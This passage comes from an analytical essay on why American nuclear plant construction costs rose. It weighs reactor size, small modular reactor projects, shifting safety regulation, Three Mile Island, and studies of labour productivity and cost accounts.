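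The effect of lead time is also hard to interpret. The Energy Information Administration warned that a long schedule didn't itself raise overnight cost. It used lead time as a proxy for factors it couldn't measure, including design changes, safety work that regulators required during construction, and poor productivity. If the rules had been stable and managers had kept work from stalling, the extra months at a large plant might have cost much less, and the savings from scale might have survived. Because the American estimates reflect the conditions of the 1970s, they can't be used to estimate what large reactors would have cost under better ones.

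The French regression that attributed the rise to reactor size has a related weakness. Its finding rests on a composite variable, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque called the "big size syndrome", that combines size with lead time and total experience. They interpret this to mean that bigger reactors were more complex and so took longer to build. That is plausible, but the data would look much the same if something else had made the later reactors slow and expensive.

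Utilities kept ordering large reactors despite the apparent lack of savings, partly because they badly underestimated how long the reactors would take to build. For the plants begun in 1966 and 1967, owners at first expected construction to last 52 months and cost $298 per kilowatt. Construction took 91 months and cost more than twice as much. The initial estimates also showed no relationship between lead time and cost, so owners counted the expected savings from a larger plant but not the cost of the delays that came with it.

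Reactor size can't be the whole explanation, because vendors kept designing large reactors long after the delays were widely known. Benson finds it puzzling that the industry still pursued the European EPR (1,650 megawatts) and South Korea's APR-1400 (1,340 megawatts) if bigger reactors were a mistake. The vendors may have been slow to learn, or large reactors may make sense for a builder who can finish them on time.

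### Equally large reactors with different costs

Size alone does not determine a reactor's cost, because large reactors have cost much less in some countries than in others. The last four French reactors, at about 1,450 megawatts each, were among the largest in the world when they opened, yet they cost far less per kilowatt than the most expensive American plants. South Korea and China have also reported low costs for large reactors, although some researchers question the figures.

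Construction times, which are easier to verify, also differ widely. In Benson's worldwide data, reactors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China took 5.5 years to build on average, about two years less than the world average. Because differences in design could explain part of that gap, Benson used each reactor's size and technical specifications to predict its construction time. Larger reactors generally took longer, but East Asian reactors opened much sooner than predicted.

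These results don't rule out size as a partial cause. A large reactor takes a long time to build, which exposes it to rule changes and management mistakes, but a country with steady rules and experienced managers may avoid most of these problems. On this reading, size made American reactors more vulnerable, and other conditions determined how much that vulnerability added to their cost.

### Small reactors as a test

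Building smaller reactors would test the explanation more directly, but even these are fairly large units. Replacing 1,200-megawatt reactors with 300-megawatt ones gives builders only four times as many units for the same capacity, or two more doublings. These would cut cost by 19% at a learning rate of 10%, and by 36% at a rate of 20%.

But the builders lose economies of scale. If doubling a reactor's size saves 13%, as Komanoff estimated, cutting it to a quarter adds 32% to the cost per kilowatt. The small reactors would then end up about 7% more expensive at the lower learning rate and 16% cheaper at the higher one. If doubling the size saves 47%, the small reactor starts at more than three times the cost per kilowatt, and two doublings of the number built fall far short of making up the difference. These comparisons assume that both sizes take equally long to build. The case for small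 reactors therefore depends heavily on moving work into factories and finishing sooner. It also depends on licensing costs, which may not shrink in proportion to the reactor.

The first prominent American attempt never reached construction. A group of municipal utilities based in Utah planned to build six 77-megawatt reactors, designed by NuScale, on a federal site in Idaho. In January 2023 the partners raised the estimated cost from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. They cancelled the project that November because too few utilities had agreed to buy the power.

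Canada has gone further. Ontario Power Generation, a utility owned by the province, is building the first of four planned 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington, on Lake Ontario. The design is the BWRX-300 from GE Vernova Hitachi, the successor to General Electric's reactor business. In May 2025 the province approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for all four, or about C$17,400 per kilowatt. The first unit accounts for C$7.7 billion of that, which leaves C$4.4 billion for each of the others. The budgeted cost per unit thus falls by 43% after the first, partly because the first unit's budget includes the shared systems, as at the French sites.

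World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the utility no longer expected to finish the first unit within its budget or by the target date of October 2030. The utility gave no new figures and expects to largely complete a review of cost and schedule by mid-2027. The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026) notes that this was the second delay, since in late 2021 the utility had suggested a date as early as 2028. Work on site has advanced, and in April 2026 the builders set the reactor building's foundation module in place 35 metres below ground.

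The utility blamed the delay and extra cost on GE Vernova Hitachi's unfinished engineering for a first-of-a-kind design, which was holding up construction and suppliers. The vendor's spokesperson replied that procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks had contributed too. Either way, this reactor is a quarter of the usual size, and its construction still began before the design was finished, a problem people often blame for overruns at large plants.

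That counts against the hope that a small reactor is automatically easy to build, but it is weak evidence about learning, because the size explanation concerns how cost changes over a series of reactors. The Utah utilities gave up on the basis of estimates, and Darlington has yet to finish one unit. Darlington's second, third and fourth reactors would provide better evidence, as would Clinch River in Tennessee, where in September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of another 300-megawatt reactor from the same vendor. Even if costs fall steadily from one unit to the next, the reactors will be both small and nearly identical, so it will be hard to tell whether their size or their shared design was responsible. To credit small size, researchers would have to show that costs fell faster than they did for large reactors built repeatedly to one design.

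## Did changing safety rules drive American costs up?

In the 1970s an American utility needed a construction permit before it started building a reactor and an operating licence before it ran the plant. The second decision came years after the first, and regulators could change the rules in between. People who blame licensing for negative learning are usually referring to this gap.

### Two licences, years apart

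To get a construction permit, a utility sent the regulator a preliminary safety analysis report, which described the plant, analysed its safety and set out how the builders would check materials and equipment. The design didn't have to be final. During construction, the utility submitted a final safety analysis report and applied for its operating licence. The regulator's staff reviewed this report while work on site continued. If they thought it incomplete or the plant not safe enough, they asked for amendments, which could mean changing the design. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) notes that a utility could refuse and hope the commissioners would license the plant anyway, but that utilities routinely complied. Refusing would have put nearly the whole cost of the plant at risk.

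The procedure let utilities start building early, but the regulator did not finish reviewing the design until much of the plant was built. (The later one-step licence was meant to avoid this.) Benson's data suggest that the problem grew. Amendments to final reports increased from the late 1960s, while amendments to preliminary reports show no trend. Among plants whose owners applied for operating licences in the same year, a one-standard-deviation increase in amendments was associated with a 29% longer review.

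Regulators' expectations were changing quickly. In November 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission began publishing regulatory guides, which recommended ways of satisfying its regulations. Pielke cites Komanoff's count of guides on design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Benson counts 36 new guides issued in 1973 and 30 revised in 1978. The guides were not binding, and some of the early ones may have explained rules already in force, so these numbers probably exaggerate how much the requirements changed.

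### Courts and hearings

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. It held that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statement for each plant, instead of relying on the utility's report, and had to consider harms other than radiation. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the commission changed its procedures. Pielke cites an estimate that the ruling affected 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing.

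Construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average, and those under review at the time took 40. The averages for operating licences were 21 and 46 months. Reviews had already been getting longer in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't have caused the whole increase.

Opponents could also object at public hearings. Linda Cohen studied these hearings in 1979, and Benson summarizes her results. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Even so, construction permits took about 11 months longer when opponents questioned the plant's protection against accidents, and about 6 months longer when they questioned its environmental statement. Procedural objections made no measurable difference. Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the staff's own uncertainty about reactor safety, and little from obstruction.

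State governments were more active at the operating-licence stage. New York State and Suffolk County fought the licence for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, arguing that the island could not be evacuated in an emergency. Across all plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of documents from the state was associated with a review about 9% longer.

Delays to construction permits probably explain little of the rise in overnight cost. They came before the utility had spent much, and they don't count towards lead time. A late operating licence was far more expensive, because the utility was paying interest on a nearly finished plant.

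### What a backfit costs

Regulators rarely imposed major new requirements on plants they had already licensed, but they did so for emergency core cooling systems. After the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, criticized these systems, the Atomic Energy Commission opened a rulemaking in January 1972. The hearings lasted about 18 months, and the commission applied the resulting criteria to existing reactors as well as new ones.

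A made-up case shows how the costs of a backfit build up. Suppose a regulator decides that the cables for two backup safety systems must run through separate rooms, so that one fire can't disable both. At one half-built plant, electricians have already installed both sets in the same room for $10 million. The steps are then:

1. Engineers find a new route, redraw it and check that the supports would survive an earthquake, for $5 million.
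2. Electricians take out the old cables for $4 million.
3. They install the new ones, on the longer route, for $12 million.
4. Meanwhile 500 other workers who need the same rooms stand idle for six months. At $10,000 a month each, that adds $30 million.
5. The plant opens six months late. Interest at 7% a year on the $3 billion already spent adds $105 million.

The backfit costs $156 million, of which $51 million counts towards overnight cost. If the regulator had announced the rule before the engineers drew the cable routes, it would have added $2 million, raising the price of the installation from $10 million to $12 million. Most of the $156 million comes from delay, so managers who could find other work for the idle crews, or fit the change in without moving the opening date, would avoid most of it.

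Rework was common at real plants. The Energy Information Administration describes case studies by a consultancy, Applied Decision Analysis, in which the average plant fell 43 months behind during construction. Redesign and rework accounted for 53% of the delay, or about 23 months. But regulators did not order all of that work. Canterbery points out that when builders tear out part of a plant because they designed or built it badly, poor management may be more to blame for the cost than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

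### Quality assurance and resident inspectors

That distinction is hard to draw where regulators checked the builders' work. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission issued eighteen quality-assurance criteria, which required builders to document how they designed, bought and installed each safety-related part, and to have people independent of the work check it. A sound weld with missing records could therefore cause nearly as much trouble as a bad weld. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that engineers, supervisors, quality inspectors and other professionals made up more than half of the labour cost of building a plant in the 1970s and 1980s.

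In the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also began to station resident inspectors at plants. Before that, inspectors visited from regional offices. An inspector on site every day will find more faults, which means more rework, but will find some of them sooner, when they are cheaper to fix. The change could therefore have raised or lowered total costs.

Komanoff studied 34 plants under construction in 1982 and found that the five with stop-work orders, the most drastic outcome, cost 15% more than otherwise similar projects. Those five may well have had the worst workmanship to begin with, in which case they would have been expensive even without the orders.

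### Putting a number on regulation

Several researchers tried to measure the total effect of regulation by comparing plants statistically, but they used different numbers to represent regulation. The Energy Information Administration reviewed studies by Mooz, Komanoff, and Paik and Schriver before making its own estimate.

| Study | Plants | Stand-in for regulation | Estimated rise in real cost |
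|---|---|---|---|
| Mooz (1979) | 55 | Date of the construction permit | $140 per kilowatt for each later year (1978 dollars) |
| Paik and Schriver (1980) | 65 | Yearly index of regulatory impact | 69% between plants begun in 1967 and in 1974, before savings from experience and size |
| Komanoff (1981) | 46 | Total nuclear capacity in the country | 49% for each doubling |
| Energy Information Administration (1986) | 67 | Date when construction began | 9.2% for each later year |

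Cantor and Hewlett's 1988 article also used the passage of time. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque list its estimate as 10% a year.

Paik and Schriver came closest to measuring regulation directly. Taken alone, their coefficient of 0.84 on the logarithm of the index would mean that a 1% rise in the index went with a 0.84% rise in cost. But they also let this effect change as the index grew and as designers gained experience, so no single percentage describes it. They estimated that experience and larger plants had held the actual rise in cost from 1967 to 1974 to 55%.

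In Komanoff's equation, cost rises with national nuclear capacity to the power 0.577, which means it rises 49% with each doubling of capacity (2 to the power 0.577 is 1.49). He chose capacity because he thought every additional reactor gave regulators more operating problems to discover and the public more reason to demand new standards. But cumulative capacity is also the usual measure of experience, so he had in effect estimated a learning rate of −49%, after controlling for several other influences, and attributed it to regulation. His theory may be right, but the coefficient would look the same if reactors had become more expensive for some other reason as the industry grew.

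The other stand-ins have much the same weakness. A count of rules rises almost every year because new rules add to old ones, and the industry's experience and the complexity of its designs rise almost every year too. As with the French data, a regression can hardly separate influences that rose together. The Energy Information Administration tried replacing the start date with a weighted count of regulations, and then with total nuclear capacity, but neither predicted costs any better than the start date did. It warned that its estimate of 9% a year combines the effects of regulation and learning. The rules added more than that if builders were learning, and less if construction workers were becoming less productive for unrelated reasons, as some economists thought. Benson left regulatory guides out of his regressions because two plants licensed at the same time faced the same guides, so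 a count of guides can't explain any difference between them.

Comparing nuclear plants with coal plants helps separate causes specific to nuclear power from general construction trends, many of which would have affected both. Multinational Monitor (1986) reports a study which found that a nuclear plant cost slightly more to build than a coal plant at the start of the 1970s and over 1.5 times as much by the end of the decade, even counting the expensive equipment that new coal plants needed to remove sulphur dioxide. Something specific to nuclear power was therefore raising its cost. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in places with pro-environmental attitudes and policies, and presents this as suggestive evidence that local opposition mattered. Neither comparison rules out other causes specific to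 nuclear power, such as the growing size and complexity of reactors.

### Three Mile Island as a test

On 28 March 1979, part of the fuel melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused licensing until February 1980 while its staff investigated the accident and reviewed the rules. The accident is a useful test because it changed the requirements for all unfinished plants at once, whatever stage they had reached.

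Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared plants finished before the Three Mile Island accident with those under construction when it happened. According to Pielke, the second group had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high and a median lead time 2.2 times as long. Pielke infers that the extra cost reflects rework and redesign, because overnight cost excludes interest. But overnight cost also includes the cost of idle labour and badly organized work, whatever caused them.

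The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the accident. Most plants in the first group had started earlier, when reactors were cheaper. Slow plants were also more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened. If work on two reactors began in 1970 and one opened in 1978 and the other in 1982, only the second belongs to the "after" group, because it took longer to build.

The Energy Information Administration's study lists each plant's cost, which allows a closer comparison. These are simple averages of overnight cost in 1982 dollars, calculated from those figures.

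| Opening date | Plants | Average cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 13 | $673 |
| 1975–1976 | 12 | $850 |
| 1977–1978 | 9 | $970 |
| After the accident, to 1982 | 8 | $919 |
| 1983–1984 | 9 | $1,614 |
| 1985 | 15 | $2,284 |

(Some of the 1985 dates were forecasts, and Shoreham, which is among them, never entered commercial operation.)

Costs had already risen 44% among plants that opened before the Three Mile Island accident could affect them. The 46 plants Komanoff studied, all finished by the end of 1978, show the same pattern more strongly. He estimated that their real cost rose 13% a year with other influences held constant.

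The first eight plants to open after the accident cost no more than the last nine to open before it. Six of the eight were second units at their sites, which may have lowered their costs, since the Energy Information Administration estimated that a first or only unit cost 41% more than a later one. The eight were also nearly complete in 1979. The big increase came at plants that opened from 1983 onwards, which still had years of work ahead when the rules changed. Expensive backfits would produce this pattern, but most of these plants had also started later, which could also explain some of the increase.

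Comparing plants of the same age partly addresses this. Of the 38 plants begun between 1968 and 1971, the 23 that opened before the accident had a median cost of $919 per kilowatt, and the 15 still unfinished when it happened had a median of $1,021. That difference is 11%, far less than a factor of 2.8. The averages are further apart, at $905 and $1,580, because five of the 15 cost more than $2,000. So the accident, or whatever had kept those five plants unfinished for so long, raised costs enormously for a minority of plants but made little difference to the typical plant of that age.

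New rules also cost some builders much more than others. McGuire 2 in North Carolina and Waterford 3 in Louisiana both entered construction in December 1971, and both were unfinished at the time of the accident. McGuire 2 cost $808 per kilowatt and Waterford 3 cost $2,132. McGuire 2 was a second unit, and its owner, Duke Power, managed the construction itself. The Energy Information Administration associated owner-managed construction with costs about 35% lower. Those two advantages would account for most of the gap.

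Csereklyei and colleagues (2016) studied reactor construction times and found that the accident had no significant effect on them. This can be reconciled with the 2.2-fold difference in medians, which also reflects the later plants' size, their later start and the slow construction that left them still unfinished when the accident happened. The accident explains less of the gap once a statistical model accounts for such differences. Neither result shows that backfits were cheap for the plants that had to make them.

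### Delays with other causes

Utilities sometimes chose to build slowly. Demand for electricity grew less than they had forecast in the 1970s, and a company that didn't yet need a plant could save cash by postponing work on it. Applied Decision Analysis classed 22% of the delay in its case studies as deliberate, which comes to more than nine months per plant. Phung (1987) recalls in *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* that requirements rose during construction, when inflation and interest rates were high and projects were taking two to three times as long as planned.

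High interest rates can account for only part of the rise. The Energy Information Administration calculated that total real cost, including interest, rose by about $2,400 per kilowatt between plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75. About $1,800 of this was overnight cost, which excludes interest. The agency could not tell how much of that $1,800 came from regulators and how much from managers. It called for detailed histories of individual plants, because more statistics of the same kind would not settle the question.

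### What the rules achieved

Defenders of the rules reply that the hazards were real. Larger reactors produced more heat after shutdown, and engineers, including some on the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, were unsure whether emergency cooling would work. Canterbery argues that stricter rules made utilities pay for risks that the public had previously borne. On this view, part of the measured negative learning reflects a change in the product, because cost per kilowatt does not adjust for safety, and a reactor from 1985 may be much less likely to have an accident than one from 1970.

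Benson tested whether tougher licensing made plants safer. He used monthly data on 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020 to count the reports operators must file after events such as unplanned shutdowns or safety-system failures. Reactors whose operating licences had taken 1% longer to review had about 0.4% fewer reports. At that rate, a plant whose review took twice as long would have roughly a quarter fewer reports. Benson allowed for the reactor's size and age, the experience of the firms that built it and the politics of its state.

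Benson doesn't claim to have shown that longer reviews prevented incidents. Careful utilities might both take longer over licensing and run their plants well, which would make the reviews look more effective than they were. But badly built plants probably had longer reviews and more incidents, which would have hidden some of the benefit. The reports also cover mostly minor events, and it is uncertain how closely they track the risk of a serious accident. The effect is also small compared with the improvement after the plants opened. A typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. If reviews did help, the benefit would still have to be compared with the cost of the delay, which Benson did not try to do.

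### Strict rules and unstable rules

Strict rules and unstable rules should affect costs differently. In the cable example, a strict rule known in advance adds $2 million to every plant, so the tenth plant built under it should cost no more than the first. The same rule imposed halfway through construction adds $156 million, but only to plants that are already half built. Neither makes costs keep rising unless regulators keep tightening the rules, as American regulators did throughout the 1970s.

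Most of the statistical studies can't separate the effect of strict rules from the effect of changing rules, because they use a date or a running total. Cooper's 2010 study is an exception, since it included both the number of Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules and the change in that number. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque list its results as a 0.18% rise in cost for the number of rules and a 0.10% rise for the change, presumably for each 1% increase. This suggests that strictness and instability each raised costs, though other things that changed over time could have affected these estimates as much as those in the other studies.

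The distinction matters for policy because a regulator can keep its rules more stable without accepting a less safe design. Pielke proposes that the law let regulators change a design during construction only if they find a substantial hazard. This limit would not have affected requirements set before construction began, and it would leave some plants running with weaknesses that regulators noticed too late.

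St. Lucie 2 in Florida gives a rough idea of what a reactor cost under strict rules when construction went well. Construction began in 1976, after most of the decade's new guides had appeared, and was still under way when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The reactor took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. That is about three times the cost of plants begun in the late 1960s, but less than a third of the cost of the most expensive American reactors. A plant on a new site would probably have cost more under the same rules, because St. Lucie 2 had the advantage of being a second unit on an existing site.

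## What do construction accounts say about the causes?

Itemized cost estimates can partly replace the plant histories that the Energy Information Administration wanted, because they show which kinds of work became more expensive. Two groups of researchers have used them to estimate how much regulators contributed to the increase. Their estimates, about 30% and 22%, are easy to misread.

### Sixty-one accounts for one reactor

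Both groups relied on the Energy Economic Data Base, a series of cost estimates that United Engineers and Constructors prepared for the US Department of Energy. The firm's *Phase 9 update (1987) report for the Energy Economic Data Base Program* describes the estimates as reference estimates that represent American construction experience at the time. They are therefore budgets for typical plants rather than records of what any utility paid.

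Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the estimated costs in 1976 and 1987 of a plant with Westinghouse's four-loop pressurized water reactor. They divided the plant's overnight cost into 61 accounts, each covering a component or a service, and calculated each account's share of the total increase. For example, if the plant's cost had risen from $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt and the cost of supervision from $50 to $150, supervision would account for 10% of the increase.

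Only a few cost accounts fell, all of them slightly. Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. The main ones were engineering in the firms' home offices, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The materials, labour and equipment for the plant's physical parts made up the other 28%. Since the reactor model was the same in both years, a move to larger reactors can't explain the increase in these estimates.

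The accounts are less helpful about why indirect costs rose. When an engineer redoes a drawing, the cost goes into the same account whether a rule changed, another team ran a pipe through the same space, or construction began before the drawing was ready.

In 1988, United Engineers and Constructors blamed the rapid growth of safety rules and technical standards, and the way owners and designers reacted to them, according to a summary by Eash-Gates and colleagues. The firm also listed constantly changing designs, too little time between engineering and construction, demands for extreme precision, and managers preoccupied with inspections. It said these problems had lowered workers' morale. By this account, regulation directly or indirectly caused most of the cost increase. But the firm didn't estimate how much each cause contributed, and as an engineering company it had some reason to blame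 regulators before engineers.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also tried to trace the indirect costs to parts of the plant. They grouped these costs by whether they arose from site labour, materials, factory equipment or safety-related components. If a building used 5% of the site labour, they assigned it 5% of the labour-related indirect costs. By this method, the largest sources of the increase were the reactor's steam-supply system, the turbine generator and the containment building. However, the method assumes that a dollar of site labour brings the same overhead in every part of the plant. It therefore tends to identify the parts with large direct costs as the main sources, whatever caused the overhead.

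### Slower work on site

Eash-Gates and colleagues measured productivity as the volume of steel or concrete that crews installed per hour of work. Between 1976 and 1987, it fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by about 14%. Eash-Gates and colleagues say that nuclear productivity fell five to six times faster. Falls of 40% and 50% are only about three to four times as large as 14%, so the researchers were presumably comparing yearly rates or a different span of years. Either way, the general decline in construction productivity can explain only a small part of the decline at nuclear sites.

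There are signs that the decline began before the accident and was not confined to reactors. A University of Texas study, *Factors influencing the motivation and productivity of craftsmen and foremen*, quotes a construction expert at an Oregon utility who said craft productivity had fallen 4% a year since 1970 across nuclear and fossil-fuel plants. At that rate, productivity in 1980 would have been about a third lower than in 1970. This is one person's figure, and it doesn't separate the two kinds of plant. But if productivity did fall at fossil-fuel plants too, reactor safety rules can't fully explain the decline.

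Surveys suggest that workers lost much of their time to delays and rework. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite one in which craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. *Work Force Motivation and Productivity on Large Jobs* (Borcherding and Garner, 1981) reports on questionnaires and interviews covering more than 1,300 craftsmen and foremen at eleven power plant projects and a nuclear processing facility. Each worker lost an average of 23.1 hours a week to delays and another 5.7 to redoing work. Together these are 72% of a 40-hour week, so the 75% figure probably includes rework as well as waiting.

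*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* lists the hours lost to each kind of delay in a 1980 report on the survey:

| Cause of delay | Hours lost per worker per week | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for materials | 6.8 | 28% |
| Overcrowded work areas | 4.6 | 19% |
| Waiting for tools | 4.3 | 18% |
| Crews getting in each other's way | 3.5 | 15% |
| Waiting for inspections | 2.6 | 11% |
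| Waiting for instructions | 2.3 | 9% |

Waiting for inspections took 6.5% of the working week, and some inspectors would have worked for the builder. Regulation may also have lengthened other delays, for instance when a new rule held up a drawing or safety-grade materials took longer to arrive. It is much less likely to have caused tool shortages. The mix of delays was similar at all eleven plants, although the total hours lost varied widely.

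In *Motivating Foremen on Large Construction Projects* (1980), 35 foremen at five nuclear sites named waiting for decisions, particularly from engineers, as the most frequent obstacle. This is consistent with crews building from unfinished designs, but it doesn't explain why the engineers were late.

The 75% figure can't by itself explain rising costs, because there is no comparable figure for earlier plants. If workers had lost 60% of their hours in 1970, a rise to 75% would have cut their useful time by more than a third, which is close to the measured fall in productivity. If they had always lost 75%, these delays would explain none of the fall. The 75% figure is also the workers' own estimate.

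Even accurate figures might be a poor guide to output. *Labor Productivity and Work Sampling* (1991) examined records, mostly from nuclear sites, of the share of their time workers spent directly on construction, and found no relation between that share and productivity. The share even rose after Three Mile Island, while crews installed steel and concrete more slowly. The amount installed per hour is therefore better evidence of the decline in productivity than the survey, although the survey suggests possible causes.

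### The containment building

To estimate how much of the slowdown was due to safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. It is the plant's largest safety-grade structure, and its simple shape let them take dimensions from published drawings. They calculated its direct cost per watt of plant capacity by adding up terms of this form for the foundation, shell and dome:

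$$\frac{V}{Q}\left(fp + \frac{w}{v}\right)$$

Here *V* is the structure's volume, *Q* is the plant's electrical output, *f* is the share of the volume that a material fills, *p* is the material's price, *w* is the hourly wage, and *v* is the volume a worker installs in an hour. If *v* halves, the labour cost per cubic metre doubles.

When several of these quantities change at once, their effects multiply, so the researchers used logarithms to divide the increase among them. For example, if a wall's volume grows by 50% and crews work half as fast, its labour cost triples, from $100 to $300. The logarithm of 1.5 is 37% of the logarithm of 3, and the logarithm of 2 is the other 63%, so the method attributes $74 of the $200 increase to volume and $126 to slower work.

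Between 1976 and 1987 the building's design stayed the same, and its cost rose mostly because installation slowed. For 1987 to 2017, the researchers compared that design with Westinghouse's newer AP1000, in which air flowing between a steel vessel and a separate concrete building can cool the reactor in an emergency. The steel and concrete had resisted loads together in the older design, but now each had to do so separately, so both had to be thicker. The steel became five times as thick, which by itself accounted for about 70% of that period's increase. Crews would have had to install steel ten times as fast to keep the cost from rising.

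The 30% figure comes from a further step, in which Eash-Gates and colleagues assigned each of these changes to a broader cause. They divided the slower work of 1976–1987 among three:

- "Process interference, safety" covers the effect on the work of inspectors and other safety staff at the site, including resident inspectors.
- "Worsening despite doing" covers problems that regulators did not directly cause, such as low morale and missing tools.
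- "Research and development" covers changes that needed long preparation away from the site.

The researchers attributed roughly 30% of the cost increase to research and development and 70% to the two on-site causes. Safety interference made up about 30 points of that 70, leaving about 40 for worsening despite doing. These shares are close to an even three-way split. The researchers assigned the causes using patents, journal papers, regulatory documents and the worker survey, none of which can show how many hours of delay each cause produced.

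The category names also make it easy to misread the 30% as the effect of regulation in general. The researchers' research and development category included setting up quality-assurance programmes in response to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. If that counts as regulation, the regulatory share could approach 60%. Changing rules may also have caused some of the lost morale. But a safety inspector who stops bad work isn't responsible for all the delay that follows.

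The years covered by the 30% for safety interference are also unclear. Eash-Gates and colleagues say it applies to 1976–2017, but they also say that 80% of the increase came after 1987, mainly because of the new design, which they count as research and development. Research and development should then account for most of the increase over the whole period, but they attribute only 30% to it. The split makes more sense for 1976–1987 alone. If it covers only those years, safety interference explains only about 6% of the increase to 2017 (30% of the 20% that came before 1987), plus whatever it added later.

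The new design was also partly about safety, since it reduced the need for operators to act in an emergency. But the patents and papers also mention simplicity and ease of construction, so not all of its cost can be attributed to safety, let alone to regulation.

The building's direct cost was only 3–4% of total plant cost in 1976 and 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues argue that it still offers lessons for other structures built on site, because civil works make up 30–50% of a plant's cost. Their argument is reasonable for the effect of slow concrete work, but much less so for the earlier 30% figure, since pipes, cables and pumps have different inspection rules. Their main model also leaves out indirect costs, which made up most of the increase for the plant as a whole. When they added estimates of these costs, productivity became slightly more important.

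MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* says many of the excess costs came with delays caused by last-minute design changes to suit local conditions. This is plausible, but Eash-Gates and colleagues, whose study the article covers, didn't measure the cost of such changes and left the question for future research.

### A well-run plant and a median one

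The second estimate compares two versions of a 1,144-megawatt pressurized water reactor, both from United Engineers and Constructors' 1987 update. One represented the median American experience, and the other a small group of plants at the low end of the cost range.

| | Well-run plant | Median plant |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost | $1.456 billion | $2.529 billion |
| Overnight cost per kilowatt | $1,273 | $2,211 |
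| Construction time | 72 months | 98 months |

The median plant cost 74% more than the well-run version, although both had the same capacity and would have faced much the same rules by the time they opened. This suggests that management and local circumstances greatly affected cost. But the well-run version represents some of the cheapest plants of its time, which may have had good luck as well as good managers.

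Forsyth and colleagues call the cost difference an "overrun", although it is a gap between two different plants. Financing at 4% interest adds $238 million, bringing the gap to $1.31 billion. They attribute 48% of this total to rework, 30% to low productivity, 18% to the extra financing and 4% to late deliveries.

They distinguished causing a cost from being paid for it. If the reactor vendor makes a mistake in a drawing, a factory may have to stop production and site crews may have to wait for the part. The owner pays the factory, the crews and the bank for the lost time, although the vendor caused the delay.

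| Party | Share of extra cost caused | Share of extra cost received | Share of the 26-month delay caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 38.2% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 30.7% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Creditors | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |

"Design and management" includes the vendor, the architect-engineer and the firm managing construction. Forsyth and colleagues assign no costs to the regulator because they treat its fees as negligible. A breakdown of costs by who was paid, such as the 61 accounts, would therefore not show any of the regulator's influence.

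The column of causes depends heavily on assumptions. Most of the regulator's share comes from rework, which the model represents as a factor that multiplies direct costs. To get from the well-run plant's cost to the median plant's, the factor had to be 1.327, once the researchers had allowed for late deliveries and assumed that crews were 25% less productive. They took that productivity figure from the Vogtle project in Georgia, decades later. They then split the factor into three:

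$$1.327 \approx 1.127 \times 1.063 \times 1.107$$

The 1.127 is for mistakes by a moderately competent architect-engineer, and the 1.063 is for mistakes by fairly competent subcontractors. Forsyth and colleagues chose both competence levels themselves. They attribute the remainder, 1.107, to construction starting before the design was complete. They assign all of that to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because it often required design changes in that era, though they acknowledge that designers were probably responsible for some of it.

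The researchers calculate the regulator's part as a remainder, so it shrinks or grows with how competent they assume everyone else to be. The first row below is their result, and the other rows were recalculated with their equations.

| Assumption | Regulator's share of the extra cost |
|---|---|
| Fairly competent subcontractors, regulator to blame for unfinished designs | 22% |
| Moderately competent subcontractors | about 10% |
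| Subcontractors who cause no rework | about 35% |
| Designers and managers to blame for unfinished designs | about 2% |

Forsyth and colleagues probably understate the regulator's role in low productivity. They used the worker survey and assumed that regulators could have caused only the inspection delays. They attributed about half of those delays, or 5% of the lost hours, to the regulator. If workers were waiting for instructions because a rule had just changed, that time is attributed to the subcontractors and designers.

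The researchers also estimated the delay from late deliveries as a remainder. Rework and low productivity explained about 17 of the 26 months of delay in the model, and the researchers assigned the other 9 to equipment suppliers. The model also matches the median plant's total cost better than its separate cost components. It overestimates the cost of factory equipment by 29% and underestimates indirect costs by 10%.

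These weaknesses matter less for the researchers' purpose, which was to show how contracts can penalize firms for other people's mistakes. The researchers describe their model as a stylized exercise and do not claim to have measured the faults at any real plant.

### Why neither figure is regulation's share of nuclear cost

A comparison between two plants doesn't measure any cost they share. If the rules of the 1980s required $300 million of extra cable, concrete and paperwork at both plants, none of it appears in the $1.31 billion gap or in the regulator's 22%. The shared costs may have been large. The well-run plant cost $1,273 per kilowatt in 1987 dollars. The Energy Information Administration's average for plants begun in 1966 and 1967 was $623 in 1982 dollars, and inflation between 1982 and 1987 explains only a small part of the difference. Safety requirements could explain much of the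 rest, but so could other changes in how companies built reactors.

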